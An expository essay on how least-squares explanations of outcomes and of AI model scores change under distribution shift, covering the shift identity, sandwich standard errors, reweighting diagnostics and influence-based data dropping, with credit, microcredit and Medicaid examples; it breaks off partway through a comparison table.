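# How regression-based explanations hold up when the data distribution shifts

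## What a least-squares explanation describes

A regression-based explanation is a set of fitted linear coefficients meant to explain what drives an outcome or an AI model's output. Economists and medical researchers have long relied on such explanations. Auditors of machine-learning systems now use them too, because a model with hundreds of inputs is hard to describe briefly in any other way. People fit the coefficients to one set of cases and then apply them to others, so it matters how well they hold for the new cases.

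In consumer credit, for example, a US lender that declines an application must state specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to obtain them, and the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, according to *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026). If the scoring model is too complicated to read, an analyst might run it on past files, fit a linear regression to the scores using a few inputs, and read the coefficients as the model's reasons.

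Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, did roughly this with real credit-bureau data. They trained a boosted-tree model (a sum of many small decision trees) on about 300,000 files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012, using 518 variables to predict default within two years. Then they regressed the model's predictions on five of the variables. The percentage of a person's accounts that were ever delinquent had a coefficient of +0.26, which looks sensible. The number of accounts ever 60 or more days late had a coefficient of −0.27. If we read that coefficient as a reason for the prediction, it would mean that being seriously late on more accounts lowers a person's predicted risk of default. Yet in the same data this variable has a correlation of +0.33 with default.

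The two numbers need not conflict. The correlation compares people who have many late accounts with people who have few, while the coefficient makes that comparison among people who match on the other four listed variables, including the percentage of accounts ever delinquent. Among people with the same percentage, a higher count of late accounts might just mean having more accounts. That explanation is a guess, but the coefficient certainly depends on the other variables. In Blattner and her co-authors' table, the coefficient on late accounts is +0.05 when the outcome is default itself and all eight of the table's variables are in the regression.

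### Fitting the line

Ordinary least squares is the standard way to fit such a line. Each case i has a list of inputs xᵢ, which starts with a constant 1 so that the line can have an intercept, and an outcome yᵢ. The method picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared misses, Σ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)², as small as possible. With the inputs stacked into a matrix X, one row per case, the answer is

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

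The residual of case i is yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ̂, the observed value minus the fitted value. Its leverage is hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the case's inputs get further from those of the other cases. If yᵢ rises by one unit, the fitted line at xᵢ rises by hᵢ. An applicant with thirty late accounts has high leverage in a sample where most people have none. High leverage is not harmful by itself. If the applicant's score lies on the line fitted to the other cases, deleting that applicant leaves the line unchanged.

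The standard error of a coefficient estimates how much the coefficient would vary from one sample to the next if every sample came from the same population. In the textbook formula, it is the square root of the coefficient's diagonal entry in σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where σ² is the variance of the scatter around the line. *The Truth about Linear Regression* (Shalizi, 2024) explains that the variance of the estimates rises as the linear fit gets worse and falls as the sample grows and as the inputs become more spread out and less correlated with each other.

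### The coefficients of a population

Write P for the source distribution, the one that produced the data. With unlimited data from P, the estimate β̂ would settle on the population coefficients

β(P) = E_P[XXᵀ]⁻¹E_P[XY],

where X is now the input list of a random case, Y is its outcome and E_P is an average over P. The formula comes from minimising the average squared miss, E_P[(Y − Xᵀβ)²]. Setting its derivative to zero gives E_P[X(Y − Xᵀβ)] = 0, and solving for β gives the line above.

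That derivation does not require the true relationship to be linear. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, show that β(P) exists if the variables have finite variances and no input is an exact linear combination of the others. Shalizi calls using a line "a choice, not a hypothesis". β(P) is like an average in this respect. A town's average income exists even if nobody earns that amount, and nobody expects it to match the next town's average. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, list the best linear coefficients alongside the mean and the median as statistics of a distribution. They argue that explanations of AI models are statistics too, computed from the model's function and often from a distribution as well.

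Suppose a model's risk score is exactly u², where u is the fraction of a credit limit that the applicant is using, and the source applicants are spread evenly between u = 0 and u = 1. The population slope is then 1 and the intercept is −1/6. β(P) is well defined even though the score is not linear in u.

### Three gaps between the line and its use

Someone who reads a fitted coefficient as a reason, and applies it to a new group of people, has to cross three gaps.

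- Sampling error is the distance from the estimate β̂ to β(P). With 100 applicants in the made-up example, the standard error of the slope is about 0.03. With 10,000 it is about 0.003.
- Approximation error is the distance from the line to the true average outcome at each input. In the example the line is 1/6 too low at both ends and 1/12 too high in the middle, and more data will not change that.
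- Shift is the distance from β(P) to β(Q), where Q is the target distribution, meaning the distribution of the cases the explanation will be used for. If the target applicants spread evenly between u = 0.5 and u = 1, the best slope for them is 1.5. (The next section explains why slopes move.)

A standard error measures only sampling error. With 10,000 source applicants, an analyst would report a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.994 to 1.006 for the slope. That interval is correct for the source population, but the target slope is 1.5. A larger source sample would narrow the interval without moving it toward 1.5.

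The textbook standard error can even get sampling error wrong. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, split the miss around the population line into two parts: nonlinearity, which is the true average outcome minus the line, and noise, which is the outcome minus its true average. The textbook formula treats both as interchangeable random scatter. The "sandwich" formula does not. It estimates the variance of β̂ as

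(1/n) · E[XXᵀ]⁻¹ E[δ²XXᵀ] E[XXᵀ]⁻¹,

where n is the sample size and δ is the whole miss, and it stays valid in large samples when the truth is curved. In a regression on 505 Los Angeles census tracts, from a study of homelessness, the standard error for the percentage of industrial buildings went from 0.32 with the textbook formula to 0.59 with the sandwich. The ratio of the coefficient to its standard error fell from 2.8 to 1.5, enough to turn a finding into a non-finding. So the sandwich is the better default here, though it is still a measure of sampling error and nothing else.

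Approximation error is easy to overlook because least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with every input in the regression, whatever the true relationship is. An analyst who checks for leftover correlation will therefore always find none. Very different models can also share the same coefficients. Blattner and her co-authors study a regulator who sees only a five-variable summary of a lender's model and dictates its coefficients. The lender's best response is to change the linear part as required and keep whatever remains of its preferred model after subtracting that model's own linear fit. The regulator then approves the summary without examining the remainder.

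The remainder also links approximation error to shift. It is uncorrelated with the five inputs under P but may be correlated with them under Q, so a model that meets the regulator's coefficients on one population can miss them on another. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) has a similar theorem about a simplified model that predicts almost as well as the true one on the source data but is wrong in an unlikely region of inputs. A new distribution that puts more weight on that region increases the simplified model's error without hurting the true model's performance.

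### Source, target and two kinds of shift

In the lending example, source and target differ from the start. Blattner and colleagues fitted their summaries on people who had obtained a card, but the people with a right to reasons are those a lender turned down. In their data, which include both groups, on average 12 percent of accounts had ever been delinquent among those accepted, compared with 24 percent among those rejected. The average number of unpaid collections was 0.7 for those accepted and 2.4 for those rejected.

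Analysts have to assume that something stays fixed between source and target, because otherwise source data would be no guide to the target. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the inputs, while the distribution of the outcome given the inputs stays the same. For example, a hospital's patients may be older than those in the vendor's data, but patients with the same record run the same risk. Under conditional shift, the distribution of the outcome given the measured inputs changes, as when people with the same credit file repay less often during a recession than before it.

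The terms for these shifts vary between papers. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses "concept shift" for a change in the outcome given the inputs, and Blattner and colleagues call a change in the target function "model shift". *TAFFY* (2026) uses "conditional shift" for a change in the inputs within each class of outcome, not a change in the outcome given the inputs.

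The word "measured" matters in the definition of conditional shift because the shift can come from a change in how a measured input correlates with an unmeasured one. Shalizi simulates an outcome that equals X + Z plus a little noise, and regresses it on X alone. His fitted slope is 1.2 when X and Z have a correlation of +0.1, and 0.79 when the correlation is −0.1. The separate distributions of X and Z stay the same, as does the outcome's dependence on both, so an analyst who never measured Z would have little to notice. The difference between the fitted slopes also combines two of the gaps. The population slopes are 1.1 and 0.9, so the shift accounts for 0.2 of the difference, and sampling error, with 100 points per fit, accounts for the rest.

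The same thing happens when an analyst summarises a 518-input model with five inputs. Because the model is a fixed function, a new population can cause only covariate shift relative to all 518 inputs. Relative to the five, it can also cause conditional shift, because the model's average score at given values of the five depends on how the other 513 are distributed. The relationship between the score and the five inputs can therefore change even if the model is frozen.

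### When the outcome is a model's output

Explaining a model's scores differs from explaining defaults in several ways, and most of them help the analyst.

A model's output may contain no noise. A typical credit model always returns the same score for the same file, so a regression that includes all the model's inputs has residuals that come entirely from nonlinearity. (Language models that pick their words partly at random are an exception.) The regression still has sampling error. Buja and colleagues draw two sets of five points from the same noiseless curve and get two different lines because the points fall in different places. All of the 0.03 standard error in the u² example arises this way, and the textbook formula would give 0.026.

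The analyst also often chooses the inputs. Someone studying defaults is limited to real borrowers, whereas someone studying a model can feed it invented ones. The distribution from which an explanation method draws these inputs is called its query distribution, and it then serves as P. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) makes the choice of distribution explicit. Its method describes an applicant by yes-or-no features and gives variants of that applicant a probability that is multiplied by e^(−σ) for each feature that differs. The user sets σ, and σ = 0 makes all combinations equally likely. In the paper's illustration, a borrower with an 8 percent interest rate is told that a low debt ratio took 3 points off the rate and a short credit history added 11. The method computes these figures by optimising over the distribution the user chose.

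Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) show in *Do not explain without context* how much the choice of reference group can matter. They explained one model's prediction for one loan customer against three reference groups, using Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the reference group's average prediction among the inputs. Monthly income mattered most when the reference group was all customers or those who repaid. When it was those who defaulted, the number of times the customer had been 90 days late and the use of revolving credit mattered more than income, and the contribution of revolving credit changed sign. US lending rules don't settle which comparison is right, because the official interpretations describe both comparison with applicants at or just above the passing score and comparison with all applicants.

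The right choice of explanation depends on whether it is meant to describe the model or the world. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two versions of Shapley values. One breaks the correlations between inputs, so an input that the model never reads gets no credit. The other keeps the correlations and spreads credit across related inputs. On a model of loan default, they reset each applicant's top-ranked features to the average. The predicted risk fell far more when the features were ranked by the version that breaks correlations, which makes that version more useful to a rejected applicant who wants a different decision. On gene data with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the version that keeps correlations found more of the 40. A least-squares summary fitted to real data also keeps the correlations. It can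 give a large coefficient to an input that the model ignores if that input is correlated with one that the model uses and the summary leaves out.

An analyst explaining a model can usually query it again, which is perhaps the most useful difference from explaining the outcome itself. Blattner and colleagues had 50,000 files of rejected applicants. A lender with files like these can score them, refit the line and estimate β(Q) directly, with only sampling error. An outside auditor who has the published coefficients but no access to the model cannot do this. Someone who wants to explain default itself cannot do it either, because no one observed whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

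## Why the best-fitting line changes with the data distribution

An analyst who refits the line on target cases can see that the coefficients have changed. A little algebra explains why, and it helps people who cannot refit the line judge the risk.

### The shift identity

Let r = Y − Xᵀβ(P) be the residual from the source line. Every case, source or target, then satisfies Y = Xᵀβ(P) + r. Substitute this into the formula for the target coefficients, β(Q) = E_Q[XXᵀ]⁻¹E_Q[XY]. The first part gives back β(P), and what remains is the change:

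β(Q) − β(P) = E_Q[XXᵀ]⁻¹E_Q[X·r].

The input list X starts with a constant 1, so the first entry of E_Q[X·r] is the average source residual among target cases. Each remaining entry is the average product of one input and the residual among those cases. Least squares makes the corresponding averages zero under P, and the coefficients stay the same exactly when the averages are also zero under Q. With a single input, the slope changes by Cov_Q(x, r)/Var_Q(x).

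In the earlier example, the risk score is u², and applicants are spread evenly over 0 to 1 in the source and over 0.5 to 1 in the target. The average source residual among the target applicants is exactly zero, so an auditor who checked only the average error would find nothing wrong. But the residual rises from −0.08 at u = 0.5 to 0.17 at u = 1. Among the target applicants, its covariance with u is 1/96 and the variance of u is 1/48. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.5, so the slope of the best-fitting line increases from 1 to 1.5.

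It helps to split the identity by cause. Write μ_P(X) and μ_Q(X) for the average outcome at given inputs in the source and the target. Then

E_Q[X·r] = E_Q[X(μ_P(X) − Xᵀβ(P))] + E_Q[X(μ_Q(X) − μ_P(X))].

The first term is the source line's approximation error, averaged over the target's inputs. It is zero if the true relationship in the source is a straight line. The second term is conditional shift, which is zero if the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way in both populations. This is always the case when the outcome is a frozen model's output and the regression includes all of the model's inputs.

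### Covariate shift moves a line only if the truth is curved

*Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Brown and colleagues, 2019), the published version of the paper that split the residual into nonlinearity and noise, proves exactly when covariate shift can change the least-squares coefficients. Among populations that share the same average outcome at each input value, two can have different coefficients if and only if that average is a nonlinear function of the inputs.

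One direction follows from the identity, because the first term is zero when the line is correct. For the other direction, suppose a population has a curved relationship and we mix in a small fraction t of cases at a single input value. The first entry of E_Q[X·r] is t times the gap between the curve and the line at that value. A straight line can't match a curve everywhere, so adding cases where they differ changes the coefficients.

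White (1980) studied least squares as an approximation to an unknown curve in *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*, and Buja and colleagues credit him with much of the groundwork.

People tend to interpret different slopes as different mechanisms. Berk and colleagues imagine a study of income and education among men and women in one industry. Income depends on education through the same curve for both sexes, but the two groups have different levels of education. Straight lines fitted to each group will have different slopes because the groups fall on different parts of the curve, but an analyst may conclude that employers reward women's education differently. Berk and colleagues make the same point about meta-analysis, where trials of one intervention can appear to disagree because their participants started from different baselines.

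A reader can spot the problem by comparing the two input distributions when there is only one input. Buja and colleagues warn that with several inputs, the effect on the coefficients can be almost impossible to diagnose from published summaries that describe each input separately.

### One parabola, three slopes

In the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions*, Ding (2024) works through the simplest case, where the average outcome is y = x² and only the distribution of x changes.

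- If x is uniform on (−1, 1), the best line is flat, with slope 0 and intercept 1/3.
- If x is uniform on (0, 1), the slope is 1 and the intercept is −1/6.
- If x is uniform on (−1, 0), the slope is −1 and the intercept is −1/6.

Depending on the population, an analyst could correctly report "no effect", "positive effect" or "negative effect" for the same parabola.

These are large shifts, but a small one is enough to decide the sign. Keep x uniform within each half of (−1, 1), and put probability (1+δ)/2 on the positive half. Then E[x] = δ/2, E[x²] = 1/3 and E[x³] = δ/4, so the covariance of x with x² is δ/4 − δ/6 = δ/12 and the variance of x is 1/3 − δ²/4. Dividing gives

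slope = δ/(4 − 3δ²).

The slope has the sign of δ. If 55 percent of cases are positive, it is about +0.025, and if 45 percent are, it is about −0.025. Both are small, and someone who looked at the size of the coefficient would say that x has almost no linear effect. But readers often look at the sign and the significance. With 10,000 cases and no noise the standard error is about 0.0065, so one analyst would report a clearly positive slope and the other a clearly negative one. The slope grows slowly at first. It is 0.15 with 75 percent of cases on the positive side and 0.38 with 90 percent. (The s-value, which is high when a small distribution shift can bring a parameter to zero, would be high for the slope in the 55 percent population.)

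Buja and colleagues express the population slope as an average of the slopes of the lines through every pair of cases, with each pair weighted by the squared distance between its inputs. On the parabola, the line through the points at x and x′ has slope x + x′, so a population with more cases on the right has more pairs whose line slopes upward.

Some shifts don't change the slope. On this parabola, every symmetric input distribution with mean m gives a slope of 2m, whatever its spread. A target with the same mean as the source and twice the spread would therefore give the same slope but a different intercept.

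Ding describes the dependence on x as a problem for external validity, or whether a finding holds outside the study that produced it. He writes that the usual remedy is to assume that the average outcome is linear in the inputs. If it is, the coefficients are stable under covariate shift, but fitting a line does not make the assumption true.

### Why a narrow range makes a line look correct

Analysts check for curvature, and the check can work well when there are few inputs. In Ding's simulations with 200 cases and two inputs, residual plots bend visibly when the true relationship is quadratic. The check is much less reliable when the source data cover a narrow range of input values.

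On the parabola, the best-fitting line over an interval of width w has an error of at most w²/6, so halving the interval cuts the largest error to a quarter. If x is uniform on (0.8, 1.0) in one population and on (−1.0, −0.8) in another, the line fitted to each accounts for more than 99.9 percent of the variance in y and is never off by more than 0.007. But the slopes are 1.8 and −1.8, so each line would be badly wrong about the other population.

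Noise makes the curvature even harder to detect. If outcomes in the first population scatter around the parabola with a standard deviation of 0.1, an analyst needs about 4,500 cases before the coefficient on a squared term would typically reach two standard errors. With fewer cases, most analysts would keep the straight line, and their predictions within the same range would be only slightly less accurate.

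A good fit on the source is evidence about inputs within the source's range, but little evidence about inputs outside it. Buja and colleagues add that this range is hard to judge with several inputs, because a target case can have an ordinary value for every input but a combination of values that is rare in the source. Residual checks also lose power as the number of inputs grows. Buja and colleagues cite work by Enno Mammen showing, roughly, that with many inputs the residuals tend to match the model's assumptions whatever the true errors are like.

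### Correlated inputs magnify the change

The other factor in the identity, the inverse of E_Q[XXᵀ], can turn a tiny leftover correlation E_Q[X·r] into a large change in the coefficients.

Suppose the target distribution has two inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The variance is 1.99 along the direction of their sum, (1, 1)/√2, and 0.01 along the direction of their difference, (1, −1)/√2. Multiplying a vector by the inverse of the covariance matrix divides its component along each of these directions by the variance in that direction. If E_Q[X·r] changes from zero to a vector of length 0.01 along the difference, the coefficient vector therefore moves by 0.01/0.01 = 1. The same change along the sum would move it by about 0.005.

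A move of length 1 along the difference raises one coefficient by 0.71 and lowers the other by 0.71. Coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 would become 1.21 and −0.21, and a reader would conclude that the second input now works in the opposite direction. Yet the root-mean-square change in the predictions is only 0.1, because few cases have inputs that differ by much. Someone who uses the line only to predict may not notice the change, but it alters any explanation based on the coefficients. The late-payment coefficients that Blattner and colleagues found in credit data, +0.26 and −0.27, may be fragile in this way because the two variables measure related things.

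When inputs are correlated, sampling error in the fitted line can also cause larger prediction errors after a shift, even if the true relationship is linear. In *Out of the Ordinary*, Eyre, Creager and colleagues (2023) derive the expected squared error of a least-squares fit on new inputs, assuming a linear outcome with random noise. The error is large when the target varies a lot along directions in which the source barely varied, which they call spectral inflation. In the two-input example, if the inputs have a correlation of 0.99 in the source and are uncorrelated in the target, their formula gives about 50 times the error that the same fit would have on a target resembling the source. They also examined the internal features of a neural network trained on a poverty-mapping dataset, and found much more spectral inflation on test data from a different distribution than on test data from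 the original one.

When the inputs barely vary along some direction in the target, β(Q) can be far from β(P), and more source data does not change that. More source data does reduce the noise in the estimate of β(P) that arises when the inputs barely vary along a direction in the source.

### A correct line can move too

Everything above except the noise result relied on the line being wrong somewhere, but conditional shift can change the best-fitting line without any such error. In Shalizi's simulation, a change in the link to an unmeasured variable altered the size of a slope, and such a change can also reverse the slope's sign.

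Consider a made-up lender that predicts a missed-payment score Y from the number of credit cards a person holds, X. Income, Z, also matters, but the lender has no record of it. All the variables are normally distributed, X and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and

Y = 0.3X − Z + noise.

If X and Z have correlation ρ, average income at a given number of cards is ρX, so the average score is exactly a straight line, (0.3 − ρ)X. In the source, richer people hold more cards and ρ = 0.5, so the coefficient is −0.2 and cards look protective. In the target, lenders have marketed cards to poorer customers and ρ = −0.1, so the coefficient is +0.4. The distribution of X and the formula for Y are the same in both populations.

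The lender could not have found this in the source data, because the residuals there show no curve or other pattern and their variance is constant. A larger sample would only have confirmed the −0.2.

Many economists would call the source coefficient biased because the regression omits income. Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Models as Approximations II*, reject that term for studies of association. In their view, the regressions with and without income have different coefficients, and neither is the true one. This view is reasonable for a single population, but it doesn't help someone who applies the −0.2 to a new one, because the coefficient depends on how income and cards are related, which can differ between populations.

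### What robust standard errors cover

The "robust" standard errors in statistical software are the sandwich errors described earlier. Their name can mislead people into thinking that they protect against these problems. Econometricians usually call them heteroskedasticity-consistent, meaning that they remain valid when the noise is larger at some inputs than at others. Buja and colleagues think this name is unfortunate because it hides that these standard errors also allow for curvature, as White showed.

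The shift identity explains why curvature causes sampling error. Each sample's mix of inputs differs slightly from the population's, so the best line for the sample's mix differs from β(P) by the amount the identity gives when Q is the sample's input distribution. These differences shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and sandwich standard errors account for them along with the noise. The shift in the best line caused by a real change of population does not shrink as n grows, and sandwich standard errors do not account for it.

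A sandwich standard error can be larger or smaller than the textbook one. In the Los Angeles homelessness data, Buja and colleagues found that using the sandwich raised the standard error for the percentage of vacant lots from 0.90 to 1.36 and lowered the one for median income from 0.19 to 0.11. In theory, the ratio of the two errors can be arbitrarily large or arbitrarily close to zero. The textbook error is more often too small, because curvature and noise both tend to be greatest at extreme inputs, where cases have the most influence on the slope. However, the sandwich needs a large sample, is less efficient than the textbook formula when the linear model is correct, and is very sensitive to extreme values.

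The statistician David Freedman raised a more basic objection when he asked why applied researchers should care about the variance of an estimator for "the wrong parameter". Buja and colleagues answer that β(P) is still a weighted average of pairwise slopes, so it describes the overall direction of an association even when the true relationship is curved. Their answer is convincing for a reader who wants to describe P, but it leaves Freedman's question unanswered for a reader who wants reasons that apply to Q.

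### Reweighting the source to look for trouble

An analyst with only source data can still test how much a coefficient depends on the mix of inputs. The method is to give some cases more weight than others and refit. If the weights depend only on the inputs, the outcome given the inputs stays the same, so each set of weights imitates a covariate shift. A coefficient that describes a truly linear relationship will not change, apart from sampling error. White proposed a test of this kind in 1980 and advised trying several weight functions. Buja and colleagues turned the idea into a graphical diagnostic in *Models as Approximations II*:

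1. Choose a variable z to reweight on. It can be any input, or a function of the inputs such as the fitted value.
2. Choose a centre ξ and give each case a weight proportional to exp(−(z − ξ)²/2γ²), where γ is the standard deviation of z. Cases near ξ then count most.
3. Refit the regression with these weights and record the coefficient of interest.
4. Repeat with ξ at each of the nine deciles of z, and plot the coefficient against ξ.
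5. Repeat the whole procedure on 199 bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the cases with replacement, to see how much of the movement could be chance.

They also use a simple "tilt test", which compares the coefficient at the last decile with the one at the first.

In the homelessness data, the percentage of minority residents in a census tract has an ordinary coefficient of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.16, so an analyst would normally dismiss it. The coefficient becomes negative and statistically significant after reweighting toward tracts where about 20 percent of residents belong to minorities, and positive and weakly significant after reweighting toward tracts where about 80 percent do. As in the parabola example, two opposite slopes nearly cancel in the average. The same regression could therefore give opposite signs in a city with mostly low-minority tracts and a city with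 mostly high-minority tracts.

The coefficient on vacant lots held up better, staying positive and mostly significant whichever input Buja and colleagues used for the weights. Its size still varied (the tilt-test p-values were 0.01 for minority share and 0.02 for median income), and it was largest in tracts with many minority residents or low incomes. They are interested in this coefficient because a city can do something about vacant lots. They argue that the variation doesn't rule out a causal effect, but it does suggest that one number cannot describe the effect everywhere.

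The diagnostic is cheap and tests the coefficient that people actually plan to use, so it seems worth running before anyone applies a linear explanation to new cases. Its limits matter too. Buja and colleagues describe it as a search tool, and they do not adjust its error bars for the number of comparisons. The tilt test compares only the two ends, so it can miss a coefficient that rises and then falls back, and the plot is the better guide. Weighting on one variable at a time can also miss a shift in how the inputs combine. (An analyst who knows the target can instead use importance weights, which make the source inputs match it.)

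Reweighting also cannot add inputs that the source never contained or reproduce conditional shift. In the credit-card example, the lender's plot would be flat at −0.2 for every ξ, while the coefficient in the target is +0.4.

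## Finding the few observations that decide a coefficient

The reweighting diagnostic weights observations by a single variable, but an analyst can also change the weights of individual observations. Setting a few weights to zero and refitting gives the coefficient without those observations. A computer can search for the most influential set of a given size, which is the group of that many observations whose removal changes the coefficient most.

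### Why dropping data imitates a shift

Suppose an analyst drops 1 percent of a sample and refits the regression. The new coefficients describe a distribution in which the dropped cases never occur and all the others are about 1 percent more common. No event's probability differs by more than one percentage point between this distribution and the original sample. If a coefficient still changes sign, the explanation would be reversed in a population very close to the sample.

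Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, give practical reasons to check whether a few observations decide a coefficient. Surveyors fail to find some people, others refuse to answer, and researchers can't safely assume that the missing people are a random selection. Even a perfect sample comes from a population that differs from the one a policy will later affect, if only because time has passed. They argue that if dropping 0.1 percent of households turned a significant rise in consumption into a significant fall, it would be hard to claim strong evidence of a rise in even slightly different populations.

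Because the choice of what to drop can depend on both outcomes and inputs, dropping data can imitate conditional shift as well as covariate shift. Like any reweighting, it cannot add cases that the sample lacks. The most influential set is a worst case, since dropping a random 1 percent of the data would usually change the coefficient very little, and a bad worst case does not by itself determine how concerned to be.

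Finding the worst case by trying every subset is impractical because there are far too many. A sample of 400 has about 1.05 billion subsets of 4, so the refits would take over 33 years at one second per regression. For subsets of 16 from 16,500 observations, they would take more than 10⁴⁶ years.

### Influence scores

Broderick and colleagues replace the search with a derivative. Give each observation a weight wᵢ, which starts at 1, and choose β(w) to minimise Σwᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)². At the minimum,

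Σwᵢxᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ(w)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to one weight, with all weights at 1, gives xᵢrᵢ − XᵀX·∂β/∂wᵢ = 0, where rᵢ is the residual. Therefore

∂β/∂wᵢ = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ.

The observation's influence score, ψᵢ, is the entry of this vector for the coefficient of interest. It equals the residual multiplied by a term that depends on how unusual the inputs are, so observations with high scores usually have both unusual inputs and a poor fit. Dropping an observation lowers its weight from 1 to 0 and changes the coefficient by roughly −ψᵢ. Dropping several changes it by roughly minus the sum of their scores.

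The full procedure for reversing a positive coefficient is short:

1. Run the regression once and compute every ψᵢ.
2. Sort the observations from the largest positive score down.
3. Go down the list until the scores add up to more than the coefficient.
4. Refit the regression without those observations.

The refit removes any doubt about the approximation. If the sign changes, the analyst has a specific set of observations that decides it, but if it doesn't, some other small set might still change it. The same method works for statistical significance if the analyst applies it to the end of the confidence interval instead of the coefficient.

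### Microcredit in Mexico and Medicaid in Oregon

Broderick and colleagues tried this on seven randomised trials of microcredit, which offers small loans to poor households. For the largest trial, which covered 16,561 households in Mexico, they regressed business profit on whether a household was in the group with access to credit. The coefficient was −4.55 dollars per two weeks (adjusted for purchasing power), with a standard error of 5.88.

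One household has an influence score of 4.95 in magnitude, which is larger than the coefficient itself. The predicted coefficient without this household is +0.40, and refitting the regression also gives 0.40, with a standard error of 3.19. If the two groups were about equal in size, this household's profit would have been about 41,000 dollars away from its group's average. Dropping 15 households, less than 0.1 percent of the sample, makes the effect positive and significant, with a coefficient of 7.03 and a standard error of 2.55.

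The original estimate was not significant, so its sign was only weak evidence of the effect's direction. The Oregon results are stronger evidence. In 2008 the state held a lottery for places in Medicaid, its public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and Finkelstein and colleagues surveyed winners and losers a year later. Winners did better on all seven health measures, and most of the p-values were well below 0.01.

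Winning raised the probability of reporting better than poor health by 2.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. Broderick and colleagues reversed the sign by dropping 156 people, or 0.67 percent of the sample, and got a significant negative effect by dropping 224. The most robust measure was reporting good health or better, where changing the sign required dropping 286 people (1.22 percent). The most fragile was the number of days on which poor health did not interfere with usual activities. Dropping 74 people (0.34 percent) changed the sign of that effect, and dropping just 11 made it statistically insignificant.

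### Why a larger sample may not help

Some arithmetic makes it less surprising that 0.67 percent of a sample can reverse an estimate almost six standard errors from zero.

Let σ denote the standard deviation of the influence scores after each is multiplied by the sample size n. In a regression with one input, σ is roughly the residuals' standard deviation divided by the input's, and it approaches a fixed value as the sample grows. The sandwich standard error of the coefficient is σ/√n.

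If the scaled scores follow a normal distribution, the top 1 percent of them average 2.67σ. Dropping one observation changes the coefficient by its scaled score divided by n. Dropping the 0.01n observations with the largest scores therefore changes it by about 0.01 × 2.67σ = 0.027σ, regardless of the sample size.

Suppose the coefficient is exactly that large. With 10,000 observations, the standard error is 0.01σ and the t-statistic, the coefficient divided by its standard error, is about 2.7. With 1,000,000 observations, the t-statistic is about 27. Dropping 1 percent of the data removes the effect in both cases, even though an analyst would call the second result overwhelming.

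Suppose a trial has two equal groups, outcomes in each group are normal with standard deviation 1, and the treatment raises the average by 0.053. Dropping the 1 percent of treated people with the best outcomes and the 1 percent of untreated people with the worst moves each group's average about 0.027 toward the other's, and the difference disappears. The trial has no outliers, and the linear model is exactly right. The difference disappears because the effect is small compared with the variation between people, which a larger sample doesn't change.

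The figure of 0.027 depends on the distribution of the scores. Broderick and colleagues prove that it can't exceed √(α(1−α)) when the analyst drops a share α, which is about 0.0995 for 1 percent. The maximum occurs when all the dropped observations have equal scores. Extreme outliers lower the figure but raise σ. In Broderick and colleagues' simulation with the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, the figure was 0.0022. If the scores in the Oregon data were normal, dropping 1 percent of people could cancel an estimate with a t-statistic of about 4. The estimate for poor health had a t-statistic of nearly 6, yet dropping 0.67 percent of people was enough to cancel it, probably because the outcome is yes or no, which gives many of the people in poor health similar, large residuals.

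A non-significant result is even easier to overturn in a large sample. With normal scores and more than about 5,400 observations, dropping 1 percent of them can turn a coefficient of exactly zero into a significant one.

### The exact effect of dropping a set

For least squares, an analyst can calculate the effect of dropping any given set without an approximation. Let S be the dropped cases, K the kept ones and β̂₋S the refitted coefficients. The shift identity, with the full sample as P and the kept cases as Q, gives

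X_KᵀX_K(β̂ − β̂₋S) = −Σ_K xᵢrᵢ.

In the original fit, xᵢrᵢ sums to zero over the whole sample, so the right-hand side equals the sum over S. Hence

β̂ − β̂₋S = (X_KᵀX_K)⁻¹Σ_S xᵢrᵢ.

*Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) gives a short direct proof of the formula for how much a coefficient changes when a set of observations is removed. For a single observation, the change is the influence score divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the leverage.

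The influence scores use XᵀX from the full sample, whereas the exact formula uses X_KᵀX_K. The difference is small if the dropped cases contribute little to the spread of the inputs. In the Mexican trial, each household's leverage was about 1/8,000 (again assuming equal groups), which is why the prediction was so accurate. But the true effect of dropping an observation with leverage 0.99 is 100 times its score.

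### How the approximation fails

Two observations can also hide each other's influence. For example, a line through the origin has a slope of −1 when fitted to many ordinary cases whose squared inputs add up to 100. Adding two identical cases at x = 100, y = 100 changes the slope to 0.99, and both new cases lie almost on the new line.

The influence scores predict that dropping both observations would lower the slope by about 0.01, but dropping both lowers it by 1.99. Dropping either one alone lowers it by only 0.01, because the other keeps the fitted line almost unchanged. Statisticians call this masking, when an observation looks unimportant until another is removed. The pair has joint influence, which means its effect is larger than the sum of the two separate effects.

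In this example the scores still pick out the right two cases, so a refit would catch the error. With some other datasets, they pick the wrong ones. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024), Huang, Burt, Broderick and colleagues looked for datasets where this happens even though the data were not designed to fool the method. In each of their datasets, dropping less than 1 percent of the cases reverses a coefficient's sign. They counted a method as failing if removing the cases it picked and refitting did not reverse the sign.

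| Data | Cases that reverse the sign | Coefficient before and after | Influence scores | Sum of exact single effects | Greedy search with exact effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distant outlier | 1 of 1,001 | about 1, about −1 | fails | works | works |
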